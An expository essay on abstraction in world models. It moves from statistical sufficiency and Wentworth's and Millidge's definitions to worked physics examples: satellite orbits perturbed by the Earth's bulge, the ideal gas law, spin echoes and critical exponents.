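# Abstraction in world models: what is kept, what is discarded, and which predictions stay reliable

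## What an abstraction keeps, and which predictions it supports

An abstraction is a description of a system that leaves out most of the detail but still supports some predictions about it. A subway diagram omits the curves of the tunnels and the depth of the stations, but a passenger can still use it to plan a journey. Physicists, programmers and statisticians work with abstractions, and each field has its own account of why abstractions succeed. Artificial intelligence researchers are also interested in abstraction because an agent's world model (whatever the agent uses to predict how its environment behaves) has to be far smaller than the environment.

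Discarded detail sometimes matters. A passenger who uses the subway diagram to judge whether two stations are within walking distance may badly underestimate the walk, because the designer distorted the distances to make the lines legible. The diagram is reliable for only some kinds of questions, and it is hard to know in advance which ones.

### Summaries, queries and sufficiency

An abstraction starts from a low-level model, a detailed description of a system whose state is X. A summary is a function f(X) that keeps some of the information in X and drops the rest. The high-level model is the description that remains. Often the summary is a coarse-graining, which groups many low-level states and treats each group as one state, as when heights are rounded to the nearest centimetre. A query is a question put to a model, such as how probable an event Y is.

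A summary is sufficient for queries about Y when

P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)].

In words, the summary gives the same probabilities for Y as the full state does. Statisticians say that X and Y are conditionally independent given f(X).

Suppose, for example, that before any tosses a bent coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and that ten tosses then give seven heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, whatever order the heads came in. With k heads in ten tosses, it is (k + 1)/12. The number of heads is therefore a sufficient summary of the record for queries about the next toss. It is not sufficient for the query "was the third toss heads?", because the record contains the answer but the count gives only a probability of 7/10.

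Entropy measures how much information the summary discards. It is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits. Before anyone tosses the bent coin, the record of ten tosses has an entropy of about 8.4 bits and the count of heads about 3.5. The count discards the other 5 bits, which describe the order of the tosses and don't help predict the eleventh.

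Predicting the effect of an action needs separate treatment. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. A summary that is sufficient for forecasting from observations can fail to predict the effects of interventions, as total cholesterol does for heart disease.

### The trouble with choosing queries afterwards

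In *What is Abstraction?* (2019), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth built a general definition from these parts. It starts with a low-level model and a set of queries Q. The minimal high-level model keeps exactly the information that bears on the queries and discards the rest. It is equivalent to the list of probabilities P[Q | low-level model].

A list of answers counts as a model because it can keep all the information in the data that is relevant to the questions. Suppose a forecaster works out from a mass of data that the probability of rain is 0.7, and then loses the data. The right probability is still 0.7, so the number has kept everything in the data that was relevant to rain. The forecaster could compute the 0.7 from any other summary that kept everything relevant, so such a summary must hold at least as much information as the number. With the bent coin, the probability (k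 + 1)/12 takes eleven values, one for each possible count of heads, so the count and the probability hold the same information. Abstractions in daily use hold more than the relevant information. For example, Wentworth remarks that a paper street map also contains the positions of all the atoms in the paper.

The definition requires someone to supply the queries, and Wentworth himself points out a difficulty with this. One of his examples is the sentence "I am going to play tennis", which lets a friend predict fairly well whether he will be holding a racket or answering his phone in the next hour. He can describe the queries this abstraction serves only as all the statements whose probabilities change when the friend hears the sentence. He calls this a kind of cheating, because if we can choose the queries after seeing the summary, anything can be an abstract map of anything. A photograph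 of one brick in Times Square would be a perfect map of New York if we asked only about the brick. Even a blank page is a perfect map for some queries because, as Millidge (2021) points out in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, every abstraction is perfect for a query that returns the same output for every input.

Wentworth's first answer was that some abstractions are "natural" because large sets of queries about a system all need roughly the same information, and which sets these are depends on the system, not on the person asking. (In later work on natural latents, he studies when two different agents would arrive at the same concepts.) One reader of the post objected that which detail to keep depends on what one wants. For people who care only about whether a cryptographic hash of a DNA string (a scrambled number computed from it) is prime, "prime-hashed DNA" is a useful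 concept. The reply in the discussion was that this is true but doesn't matter much, since writing DNA as a string in a four-letter alphabet serves a huge variety of goals and the hash serves almost none. That seems right, but "a huge variety of goals" is a matter of degree, and the post gives no way to measure it.

Another reader asked whether a summary is still an abstraction if it is encrypted and the key is supplied only as the solution to a very hard mathematical problem. By the definition it is, since all the information is there. Wentworth answered that he had in effect assumed unlimited computing power, and that he expected a version with limited computation to exclude such cases. Sufficiency concerns what information a summary contains, not how much computation it takes to extract an answer.

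### Information that reaches far away

A few months later, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), Wentworth proposed fixing the queries by position. Every variable X has a neighbourhood of other variables close to it in space, in time or in a network of causes. The summary f(X) must keep all the information in X that is relevant to variables outside the neighbourhood, and it may drop the rest. P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)] must then hold for every far-away Y, whether or not anyone is interested in it. The variables inside the neighbourhood are averaged over.

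His example of a road trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles shows how little an abstraction may need to keep. To plan the route within Los Angeles, a driver needs to know which highway the middle leg uses and roughly when it ends. The turns taken around the San Francisco Bay matter only if they change one of these.

On Wentworth's account, so much information drops out because the variables in between are noisy, and noise destroys fine detail. For example, suppose a row of clerks copies a two-digit binary number from slip to slip, and each clerk copies the first digit correctly but gets the second wrong one time in ten. The second digit has a 90% chance of matching the original on the first copy, but only a 50.6% chance on the twentieth, which is hardly better than a guess. The first digit is therefore very nearly a sufficient summary of the original number for predicting the twentieth copy,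 but it leaves out important information for predicting the first.

This rules out most cheating. The photograph of the brick fails the test, because traffic across town depends on much about Times Square that the photograph doesn't show. Some cheating is still possible, because Wentworth lets the choice of neighbourhood vary with the application. One can always draw the neighbourhood wide enough to include the subject of an awkward query, so that the summary need not cover it. The definition also doesn't guarantee that f(X) will be small. When a bank account number is sent across the world, every digit arrives intact, so every digit belongs in the summary. How much detail is lost with distance depends on the particular system and has to be established by theory or measurement.

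### Omission, idealisation and the size of the error

All these examples only omit detail, but scientific models often also include statements that the modeller knows to be false. Stuart and Kozlov (2024) report in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* that philosophers of science commonly distinguish abstraction in the narrow sense, which omits a property, from idealisation, which distorts one. For example, a physicist calculating how a block slides abstracts by leaving out its colour and idealises by setting the friction under it to zero.

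Millidge makes a related point with the frictionless plane, which is wrong as a description of any real plane but can still be a good abstraction if friction has little effect on the queries. It is not a coarse-grained version of a plane with friction, because no grouping of rough planes yields a smooth one. Suppose a surface has a friction coefficient of 0.01. On a 30-degree slope, the frictionless model overstates a block's acceleration by less than 2%. On level ground, a block launched at one metre per second stops after about five metres, but the model predicts that it never stops.

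Omissions and idealisations also tend to fail in different ways. If a model omits the value of the friction, a forecaster can still spread probability over the possible values and get a vague but fair forecast of where the block will stop. Setting the friction to zero, which is an idealisation, gives a precise forecast with no indication of its error.

Millidge proposes to grade abstractions by how far they go wrong on the queries, a quantity he calls leakiness after the programmers' adage that all abstractions leak. The procedure starts from the values in the summary. From these one constructs the probability distribution over low-level states that has the highest possible entropy while still agreeing with the summary, which amounts to assuming nothing beyond what the summary contains. One then puts each query both to this reconstructed system and to the real one, and measures the gap D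 between the two answers. Each query carries a weight p(Q) for how often it comes up, and the total is

leakiness = sum over all queries of p(Q) × D[real answer, answer from the summary].

Millidge usually uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D, a standard measure of how much one loses by relying on the wrong probability distribution. For the ten coin tosses, the count of heads has zero leakiness on the query about the next toss. If the third toss was heads, the gap on the query about that toss is about 0.51 bits, because the count gives heads a probability of 70% when the answer is certain. If that query makes up one in a hundred, the overall leakiness is about 0.005 bits.

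The proposal replaces a yes-or-no condition with a number, which is useful because hardly any real summary is exactly sufficient. However, choosing the weights is another way of choosing the queries, and the average can be excellent even when the model does badly on a rare query. The usual divergence also suits idealisations poorly, because it becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to what really happens, as the frictionless plane does. Millidge allows for other measures of the gap, and something closer to an engineer's tolerance would suit such a model better. Computing any score also requires the real answers, or data on them.

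### The Earth as a point mass

The simplest model of an orbit treats the Earth as a point with mass and no size. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists point masses, along with frictionless planes, among the stock idealisations of physics. But Newton proved that a perfect sphere made of uniform concentric layers attracts everything outside it exactly as if all its mass were at the centre. If the Earth were such a sphere, its total mass and the position of its centre would be a sufficient summary for every query about gravity above the surface.

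The real Earth bulges at the equator, where its radius is 6,378 km, compared with 6,357 km at the poles, according to Iowa State University. Cook (2025), in *The biggest perturbation of satellite orbits*, describes this flattening as the largest cause of departures from a simple elliptical orbit for satellites in low and medium orbits, and gives Legendre's formula for the Earth's gravitational potential. The potential at a distance r is that of a point mass multiplied by a series of corrections, with the k-th correction proportional to (R/r)^k, where R is the Earth's equatorial radius. Finer features of the Earth's shape correspond to higher powers, so their effects fade faster with distance. The first correction, with k = 2, represents the bulge, and its coefficient J2 is about 0.00108.

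From the expression for the radial pull in TU Delft's *Flight and Orbital Mechanics*, a set of lecture notes, it follows that the bulge strengthens the pull on a body above the equator by a fraction

1.5 × J2 × (R/r)².

The effect of the Earth's bulge is about 0.45 parts in a million at the distance of the Moon, 384,400 km. At 42,164 km, where a satellite stays over a fixed point on the equator, it is 37 parts in a million, enough to shift the required altitude by about 500 metres, as TU Delft notes. At an altitude of 400 km it is 1.4 parts in a thousand. The effect weakens with distance until it is smaller than the accuracy needed to answer the query. This is not noise in Wentworth's sense, because nothing random happens between the Earth and the Moon.

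For a satellite at 400 km in an orbit tilted 51.6 degrees to the equator, roughly like that of the International Space Station, the point-mass model predicts a period of 92.6 minutes. This is in line with the 90 to 93 minutes that NASA quotes for the station. An error of 1.4 parts in a thousand in the gravitational pull changes the period by about half that fraction, or four seconds. The model also does well at predicting the orbit's size, shape and tilt after a complete revolution, because TU Delft finds that the bulge has no lasting effect on them over that time.

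But the model also implies that the plane of the orbit keeps a fixed direction in space, and this is badly wrong. Mesarch (2018), in *GDC Orbit Primer*, a NASA briefing, gives the rate at which the plane turns. In degrees per day it is

−1.5 × n × J2 × (R/a)² × cos i / (1 − e²)²,

where n is the angle the satellite covers in a day, a is half the long axis of the orbit, i is the tilt and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For the satellite at 400 km the result is about 5 degrees a day, westward. Matson (2003), in *Nodal regression*, got 5.06 degrees for the space station at a slightly lower altitude. Tracking data bear this out. In the records on the page *Orbital elements of ISS*, the point where the station's orbit crosses the equator going north moved through 132 degrees in 26.7 days in April and May 2026. That is 4.95 degrees a day, and the formula, supplied with the orbit's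 own figures for the period, gives 4.95 as well. Anyone who relied on the point-mass model to say where the station would cross the equator would be out by some 550 km after one day.

An error of about a thousandth in the force changes the satellite's period very little but changes the direction of its orbital plane a lot. To explain the effect on the plane, TU Delft traces the satellite's path through one revolution. The extra pull of the bulge bends the path northward over the southern hemisphere and southward over the northern hemisphere. The two effects on the plane's tilt cancel, but their effects on its direction add up, so each revolution leaves the plane about a third of a degree further west. With more than fifteen revolutions a day, the total soon grows large. How much a small error in a model affects a prediction therefore depends on whether its effects on the predicted quantity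 cancel or accumulate.

Adding J2 to the summary corrects this error, and engineers make use of the turning it describes. By Mesarch's figures, the plane of a circular orbit at 700 km with a tilt of 98.2 degrees turns eastward by just under one degree a day. This matches the apparent motion of the Sun, so the satellite passes over each place with the sunlight at the same angle. Harder queries need longer summaries. The open textbook chapter *Orbital Perturbations* puts the number of coefficients at about 1,365 for a model accurate to a few metres. For some queries, even a complete description of the Earth's gravity is not enough. The time a satellite takes to sink from 450 to 425 km depends on drag from the thin upper atmosphere, and therefore on the Sun's activity and the satellite's mass and cross-section. Mesarch's estimates range from three months to three years.

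## A gas described by temperature, pressure and volume

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. If we treat them as points, the low-level state X consists of three numbers for the position of each molecule and three for its velocity, or some 10^23 numbers altogether. The summary consists of three: the number of molecules N, the volume V and the energy E. When the gas can exchange heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature T, physicists use T in place of E. The pressure P then follows from the gas law,

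PV = NkT,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

The summary can also be used to predict the effects of interventions, if they are specified in enough detail. If an experimenter doubles the volume of some helium at 300 kelvin (27 °C), its final temperature depends on the method. If the helium slowly pushes back a piston in an insulated cylinder, it does work on the piston and cools to 189 kelvin. If the experimenter instead opens a partition to an empty chamber of the same size, the helium does no work and ends up at 300 kelvin again. Neither prediction requires data on individual atoms.

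### From collisions to the gas law

Imagine a cubic box with sides of length L, and suppose that the molecules exert no forces on one another. A molecule of mass m that approaches the right-hand wall with velocity v_x bounces back at the same speed, so it gives the wall a momentum of 2m × v_x. It returns to that wall after a time 2L/v_x. Dividing the momentum by the time gives an average force of m × v_x²/L. Adding up the forces from all the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives

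PV = sum over all molecules of m × v_x².

So far the derivation has averaged over the timing of the impacts, but it still uses the velocity of every molecule. The next step replaces the individual velocities with the total energy E, which is half the sum of m(v_x² + v_y² + v_z²) over all the molecules. If the motion is equal in all three directions, the left–right motion accounts for a third of the energy, so PV = 2E/3. For a gas of single atoms, such as helium, E = (3/2)NkT, which gives the gas law PV = NkT.

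Some states badly violate the assumption of equal motion in all directions. If every molecule flew straight back and forth between the left and right walls, with N, V and E unchanged, the pressure on those walls would be three times what the law gives, and the pressure on the other four would be zero. The summary therefore doesn't exactly determine the pressure, and the law is reliable only if such states hardly ever occur.

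A similar average fixes the energy of a gas at a given temperature, and here it is easy to work out how far the true value strays. Each molecule has three components of velocity. At a fixed temperature, the energy in each component has an average of kT/2 and a variance (the average squared deviation) of (kT)²/2. The 3N components vary independently, so both the averages and the variances add up. The total energy has an average of 3NkT/2 and a variance of 3N(kT)²/2. Taking the square root of the variance and dividing by the average gives a relative spread of

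√(2/(3N)).

The relative spread is about 8% for 100 atoms and about 10^-11 for 10^22 atoms. It shrinks only because the atoms move independently. If they all sped up and slowed down together, it would be 82% for any number of atoms. As with the satellite, the result depends on whether the small errors cancel or accumulate.

This calculation assumes a probability distribution over the velocities, but a real gas is in one particular state. Physicists and philosophers disagree about what justifies treating that state as typical.

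### Nearly all states look alike

Ludwig Boltzmann explained why a gas spreads evenly through a box by counting its possible states, which is known as the argument from typicality. He divided the possible positions and velocities of a molecule into small cells, then grouped together all states of the gas with roughly the same number of molecules in each cell. These groups differ enormously in size. Goldstein explains in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* that dropping the requirement that all N molecules are in the left half of a box multiplies the volume of possible states by 2^N. With 10^20 molecules, the states in which the gas fills the box evenly outnumber all the others so heavily that the gas will soon reach one of them, unless its initial state or its dynamics is extraordinarily special.

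Boltzmann's entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the number of molecular arrangements that share the same temperature, pressure and volume. *Entropy, Gravity, and an Apparent Violation of the Second Law* (2026) uses the gas law to calculate that one mole of gas, or 6 × 10^23 molecules, gains 5.76 joules per kelvin of entropy when it expands to twice its volume. This equals one bit per molecule, the information needed to specify which half of the larger box the molecule is in.

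The usual objection is that the size of a group has no bearing on how molecules move. *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics* (Frigg, 2009) distinguishes three versions of the argument and rejects two because they ignore the dynamics. *Entropy growth during free expansion of an ideal gas* (Chakraborti, Dhar and colleagues, 2021) helps to show how much dynamics the argument needs by simulating ten million particles released from the left half of a one-dimensional box. The particles passed through one another and bounced only off the ends, yet they spread through the box, the entropy rose to its maximum, and a single run closely followed the average over many possible starting states.

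That is good evidence for typicality, but the particles started with the velocities of a gas in thermal equilibrium. They did not collide, so each kept its speed. If half had started with a speed near 1 and half with a speed near 3, those proportions would have stayed the same, and N, V and E would have given a poor estimate of how many particles were moving at a speed near 2. Chakraborti and colleagues make an exception for such cases, where the dynamics have additional conservation laws. In a real gas, collisions redistribute the speeds. Frigg's objection therefore seems right, although the premise it calls for is modest.

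### Chaos and the loss of usable detail

Wentworth's slides for *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* include the gas law as an example. In this example, "far away" means far in the future, and chaos serves as the noise.

Small errors grow quickly when billiard balls collide. Suppose balls 5.7 cm across stand in a straight line, with 50 cm between their centres, and a player's shot along the line is off by a hundredth of a degree. The cue ball hits the next ball slightly off-centre and sends it off with an error about eight times as large. The error grows by at least that factor at every collision, so the fourth ball struck leaves at about 40 degrees to the line. Heninger (2023) found a factor of about five per bounce for a pinball among round disks. At that rate, an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk in 12 bounces.

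Air molecules travel roughly 200 times their own diameter between collisions, so by the same geometry an error in their directions grows about 200-fold with each collision. Even if the directions were known to one part in 10^20, they would become unpredictable after some nine collisions, or little more than a billionth of a second. But collisions don't change N or V, and they only pass energy from one molecule to another, so an error in the total energy doesn't grow.

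The blog post *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* concludes that even a superintelligence with limited measurement precision would make the same predictions about a gas as a human scientist. It compares the gas to a randomly chosen rule that turns a million input bits into one output bit. Someone who knows the rule and all but 50 of the input bits still knows almost nothing about the output. Similarly, as time passes, the large-scale state of the gas depends on more and more decimal places of the particles' initial positions and velocities. The motion is deterministic, so the information still exists, but nobody can measure enough of it to use it.

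Chaos isn't necessary for a gas to spread out, since the gas that Chakraborti and colleagues simulated spread out without being chaotic. Without chaos, errors in the predicted positions grow only in proportion to time. Two particles whose speeds differ by Δv draw apart at the rate Δv, and in the simulation the entropy rose over a time proportional to 1/Δv, so it rose more slowly when the velocity cells were finer. Chaos does explain why extra detail about a real gas becomes useless so quickly.

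The summary must include the quantities that the particular system conserves, and chaos alone does not determine what these are. In a perfectly smooth round drum, a rotating gas would rotate forever, so the summary would have to include the rotation. With ordinary rough walls, the rotation dies away. The argument does not guarantee that the list of conserved quantities will be short.

### The least biased guess

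Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed treating statistical mechanics as a form of inference. A physicist who knows only the summary should adopt the highest-entropy distribution that agrees with it, as in the first step of Millidge's test for leakiness. Jaynes took entropy, as a measure of uncertainty, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Holmes) recounts that Jaynes came across Shannon's theory in the Princeton library as a graduate student.

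Suppose a molecule can have zero, one or two units of energy and the average is half a unit. Many probability distributions fit this average. One has a 75% chance of zero and a 25% chance of two, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The distribution with the highest entropy, 1.30 bits, has probabilities of about 62% for zero, 27% for one and 12% for two. Each additional unit of energy multiplies the probability by the same factor, 0.43. Physicists call this pattern the Boltzmann distribution, and the usual formulas for a gas at a fixed temperature follow from it.

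Jaynes's argument needs no assumptions about chaos or how molecules collide, but it doesn't guarantee that its predictions will come true. Jaynes accepts this, writing that the results are the best estimates from the available information "whether or not the results agree with experiment". For the gas in the smooth drum, someone who knew only N, V and E would reasonably but wrongly predict no rotation. Maximum entropy is a method for reasoning from a summary, and the physics determines whether that summary contains the right facts.

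### A self-contained description

If we follow the probability distribution over complete states exactly, its entropy never changes. The physicist J. W. Gibbs compared the distribution to a drop of ink in a glass of water. The ink keeps its volume but spreads into ever finer threads until the water looks evenly blue. Entropy rises only when we coarse-grain, averaging the distribution over small cells and ignoring its finer detail. Critics have concluded that the increase is an illusion, or that it only reflects the limits of human eyesight.

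Katie Robertson (2018) rejects this conclusion in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* and blames it on a common justification for coarse-graining, that our instruments can't resolve the cells. Physicists don't consult the precision of their instruments when they choose what to average over, and better microscopes are unlikely to change their choice. Limited precision also isn't enough to justify a grouping, because some groupings that match what we can observe don't yield useful laws.

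Robertson argues that a coarse-graining is justified by revealing autonomous dynamics, meaning dynamics that can be described without the discarded details. The method she defends splits the probability distribution into a relevant part, which the summary keeps, and an irrelevant part. The exact equation for the relevant part contains two terms that complicate it. One depends on the irrelevant part at the start, and vanishes if that part was zero. The other depends on the past of the relevant part, and can be simplified to depend only on the present if this memory fades much faster than the relevant part changes. When both conditions hold, the equation predicts the relevant part from its present values alone.

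If following all the detail to the end and then coarse-graining gives the same answer as coarse-graining after every small step, the discarded detail made no difference. This condition is close to sufficiency, with the future of the summary as the query. Robertson's example of a summary that probably fails it is the centre of mass of the population of Cambridge. This is well defined, but predicting where it will move next would require tracking everybody and calculating it again.

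Autonomy explains much that the other justifications leave out, including why one can predict how the density of a gas evens out from the density itself. But it isn't the only reason people coarse-grain. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) gives the counterexample of turbulence, where researchers average over the small-scale motion because of human limitations, even though the large-scale motion is not autonomous. The averaging produces artefacts, which tends to support the view that autonomy is what makes a summary trustworthy. Shalizi and Moore combine the two considerations in *What Is a Macrostate?*, where what we can observe limits the choice of groupings, and the dynamics determine which of those allow prediction without reference to the past.

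Robertson admits that her criterion won't help physicists discover new summaries. They have to propose one and then check whether its dynamics are autonomous. Robertson also argues in *Autonomy generalised* (2021) that autonomy comes in degrees.

### The laws run backwards too

All four justifications must answer an objection that Josef Loschmidt raised in 1876. If the velocity of every molecule were reversed, each would retrace its path without breaking any law of mechanics. So for every history in which a gas spreads through a box, mechanics allows another in which it gathers in one half. Ernst Zermelo added in 1896 that a gas in a closed box must eventually return arbitrarily close to its starting state. Any explanation based on mechanics must therefore account for why we only ever see gases spread out.

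Boltzmann replied that the exceptional states exist but are extremely rare. Mechanics preserves the volume of any set of states as it evolves, so the states that will have all N molecules in the left half of the container one minute from now take up exactly as much volume as the states that have them there already, a fraction 2^-N of the total. The return Zermelo described does happen, but Goldstein puts the wait for 10^20 molecules at around 10^(10^20), whatever the unit of time. Boltzmann compared Zermelo to a dice player who concludes that the dice are loaded because he has never thrown a thousand ones in a row.

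The same counting, applied to the past, implies that a gas now halfway through spreading out was probably more evenly spread a minute ago, which is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* describes David Albert's remedy, the "Past Hypothesis", which is the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The philosopher John Earman calls this "not even false", because general relativity gives no clear meaning to the entropy of the early universe. One can also apply a similar assumption to the laboratory, and state that someone pumped the gas into the left half at noon. Albert objects that this leaves unclear why the usual probabilities should hold at noon.

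Robertson concedes that her preferred method doesn't explain the direction of time either. It evolves the distribution forwards and coarse-grains at each step. The same procedure can mathematically be run backwards, but it then gives results she calls "empirically disastrous", so the physicist imposes the asymmetry by choosing the forward version. Boltzmann's equation for a dilute gas relies on an asymmetric assumption, that molecules about to collide have independent velocities. Oscar Lanford later derived a version of the equation from mechanics for most initial states, but his proof covers only about two fifths of the average time between collisions. Roberts (2023) rejects the premise of this discussion in *Does thermodynamics have a reversibility problem?*. He argues that the asymmetry of thermodynamics belongs to systems that don't conserve energy, and that the mechanics of such systems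 is asymmetric too.

Boltzmann's reply is enough to justify forecasts made with the gas law, but it doesn't support inferences about the past. A gas that fills its container evenly may have started in the left half, the right half or neither, and we can't tell which from N, V and T.

### Crowded gases and very small ones

The derivation of the gas law treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another, and at high density this idealisation fails. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals proposed a correction,

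(P + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT.

The constant b represents the space each molecule takes up, and a represents the attraction between molecules, which reduces their push on the walls. Both depend on the kind of gas. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the pressures given by the simple law and van der Waals's equation differ by 0.4%. In half a litre, the simple law gives 50 bar and van der Waals's equation gives 40 bar.

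This failure removes queries about the pressure of dense gases, and also the query "when will the gas condense?", to which the simple law always answers "never". The summary itself survives. Van der Waals still uses only N, V and T, together with two constants for the substance, and what he replaced was a false assumption about molecules. (Near the critical point, even the identity of the substance stops mattering for some queries.)

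This description also assumes that gravity can be ignored. *Gravity, Entropy, and the Second Law* (2026) remarks that textbooks in effect ignore gravity when they discuss an expanding gas, often without saying so. In a box of air one metre tall, gravity makes the pressure at the bottom only about 0.01% higher than at the top. In a large enough cloud of gas in space, gravity can pull the gas together into a star, so the prediction that the gas will spread out evenly no longer holds.

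In very small systems, errors cancel only partly. A cube of air 10 nanometres on a side contains about 25 molecules on average, but the number typically varies by about five in either direction. Ten molecules in a box will all be in the left half about one time in a thousand, whereas for a hundred molecules the chance is about one in 10^30. In such small systems, the gas law cannot give the pressure on a wall at a particular instant as a single number. N, V and T still give the right probabilities for the possible values, so they remain a good summary for predicting averages and frequencies.

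### An echo from lost detail

The experiment in *Spin Echoes* (Hahn, 1950) is a more serious challenge, because it recovered detail that seemed to have vanished. Erwin Hahn worked with hydrogen nuclei in liquids such as glycerine. Each nucleus has a spin, which makes it a tiny magnet. In a strong magnetic field, the direction of the spin circles around the field, about 30 million times a second in this experiment. A short radio pulse tips the spins sideways and sets them circling in step, so that together they produce a signal in a coil.

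The field is never perfectly even, and spins in stronger parts of it circle faster. If the field differs by one part in 100,000 between two spins, they are half a turn apart in less than two thousandths of a second. Soon the spins point in all directions, their contributions cancel and the signal disappears. Hahn then applied an identical pulse at a time τ after the first, and the signal came back at 2τ with no further pulse.

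The reason is easiest to see in a variant from *Effects of Diffusion on Free Precession in Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Experiments* (Carr and Purcell, 1954), in which the second pulse turns the spins through 180 degrees. A spin that was 50 degrees ahead of the average is now 50 degrees behind it. It still circles faster by the same amount, so it catches up after another interval τ, and all the other spins come into line at the same moment. Hahn's own pulses realign the spins only partly, but enough to produce a clear echo.

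The total magnetisation is one possible summary of the liquid. It is close to zero after the signal has died away, but it is also close to zero in a sample just placed in the magnet, which gives no echo. The magnetisation is therefore not sufficient for predicting what a pulse will do, although it works well for a sample that nobody disturbs again. Maximum entropy applied to the magnetisation alone would also miss the echo. To predict it, a physicist has to add the pulse history to the summary.

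Robertson reports that some philosophers and physicists rejected coarse-graining altogether because of this experiment. She replies that nobody should expect it to work here, since the echo depends on the discarded correlations between the spins, and the two routes give different answers. She explains why such cases are the exception by saying that "nature is kind". The reply is fair, but it would be circular if seeing an echo were the only way to recognise an exception.

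The spins in Hahn's experiment circle separately, each at a nearly constant rate, so small errors grow only in proportion to time and a single pulse can undo the spreading. Some detail is lost permanently because neighbouring nuclei disturb one another and molecules drift into parts of the field with a different strength. The echo therefore weakens as the delay τ increases, and Hahn used this to measure how fast the detail is lost. The motion of molecules in a litre of air, by contrast, is chaotic. If an experimenter reversed every molecule to within one part in 10^20, they would retrace their paths for only about nine collisions.

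## Fluids and magnets at the critical point

As a sealed glass tube of liquid carbon dioxide and its vapour warms, the liquid expands and the vapour grows denser. If the tube contains the right amount of carbon dioxide, the two densities become equal at about 31 °C and the surface between liquid and vapour disappears. This is the critical point of carbon dioxide. Magnets also have a critical point; an iron magnet gradually loses its magnetisation as it heats up, and has none left at about 770 °C.

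Just below the critical temperature Tc, the difference in density between liquid and vapour is proportional to

(Tc − T)^β.

The van der Waals equation gives β = 0.5, as does any mean-field theory, which replaces each particle's surroundings with the average over the whole system. The measured value is about 0.326. If the temperature moves a hundred times closer to Tc, the density difference shrinks by a factor of about 4.5, rather than the factor of 10 that mean-field theory predicts.

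### Fluctuations at every scale

Averaging works in an ordinary gas because the molecules vary almost independently, but near the critical point they don't. Making one patch of fluid denser than its neighbours takes very little energy there, so dense and thin patches form at every size from a few molecules up to a limit called the correlation length. This limit grows without bound as the temperature approaches the critical temperature, Tc. When the patches are about as large as the wavelength of light, they scatter it and the clear fluid turns milky.

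When the correlation length is a thousandth of a millimetre, a cube of fluid ten times as wide contains several trillion molecules but only about a thousand regions that vary independently. A molecule's surroundings are then usually denser or thinner than the average that mean-field theory substitutes for them. Physicists call numbers like β critical exponents. *Easy bootstrap for the 3D Ising model* (2023), a paper on computing them, notes that mean-field exponents would be correct in more than four dimensions, where, unlike in three, each site has enough others nearby for the average to be accurate.

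### Measuring the exponent

Experimenters took a long time to measure β accurately for fluids. Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers, in *Critical-point universality and fluids* (1977), recount that measurements within 5% of the critical temperature Tc gave about 0.35, which matched neither mean-field theory nor its successor. Measuring closer to Tc was difficult because a fluid near its critical point is so compressible that its own weight squeezes the bottom of the sample. Within about 0.01% of Tc, or 0.03 °C for carbon dioxide, the density varies too much with height for the sample to have a single measurable density.

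Hocken and Michael Moldover made use of this. They shone light through a cell of fluid 3 mm thick and used the interference pattern to work out how density changed with height. Their thermostat held the temperature steady to 20 millionths of a degree, sometimes for months. They found β between 0.321 and 0.328 for xenon, carbon dioxide, sulphur hexafluoride and a deliberately contaminated sample of sulphur hexafluoride. Sandra Greer studied a different kind of critical point, where two liquids become able to mix in any proportion. She chose isobutyric acid and water, whose densities are so similar that gravity hardly separates them, and found β to be 0.328.

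Some magnets have the same exponent β as fluids. The review *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* collects measurements of β that run from 0.315 to 0.34 for magnets whose magnetisation can point only up or down along one axis, and from 0.324 to 0.341 for the liquid–vapour transition. The best computed value is more precise than any of these. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) derives two related exponents, ν = 0.62997097 and η = 0.036297612, and the standard relation β = ν(1 + η)/2 then gives 0.32642. The method starts from the requirement that a system that looks the same at every scale must be mathematically consistent, so the calculation does not include molecules.

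Not everyone accepts that fluids belong in the same class as these magnets. *Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) cites β values of 0.34 to 0.36 for several fluids and 0.385 for heptane. These values don't settle the matter unless the measurements were made extremely close to Tc, because the measured β rises when the data come from further away. Hocken and Moldover did measure that close to Tc, so their experiments carry more weight.

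### Rewriting the model at a larger scale

The standard explanation for the shared exponents uses the Ising model, a grid of "spins" that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. The coupling K, the strength of this tendency divided by the temperature, makes two neighbours e^(2K) times as likely to agree as to disagree. The model can also represent a fluid if "up" means that a cell contains a molecule and "down" means that it is empty.

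In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed treating blocks of neighbouring spins as single spins, and in 1971 Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a method of calculation, the renormalization group.

1. Group neighbouring spins into blocks, or remove a regular fraction of the spins by summing over their possible directions.
2. Find new couplings that give the remaining spins the same probabilities as before.
3. Shrink the picture so that the remaining spins are again one step apart, and repeat.
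4. See which parameters grow from round to round and which die away.

If step 2 is done exactly, the answers to all queries about the remaining spins stay the same, but an exact calculation is rarely possible. *The Migdal Recursion Formula*, a set of SLAC lecture notes, shows that removing one spin from a square grid gives its four neighbours new couplings along the diagonals and one that involves all four. Further rounds add more couplings, so in practice physicists have to truncate the list.

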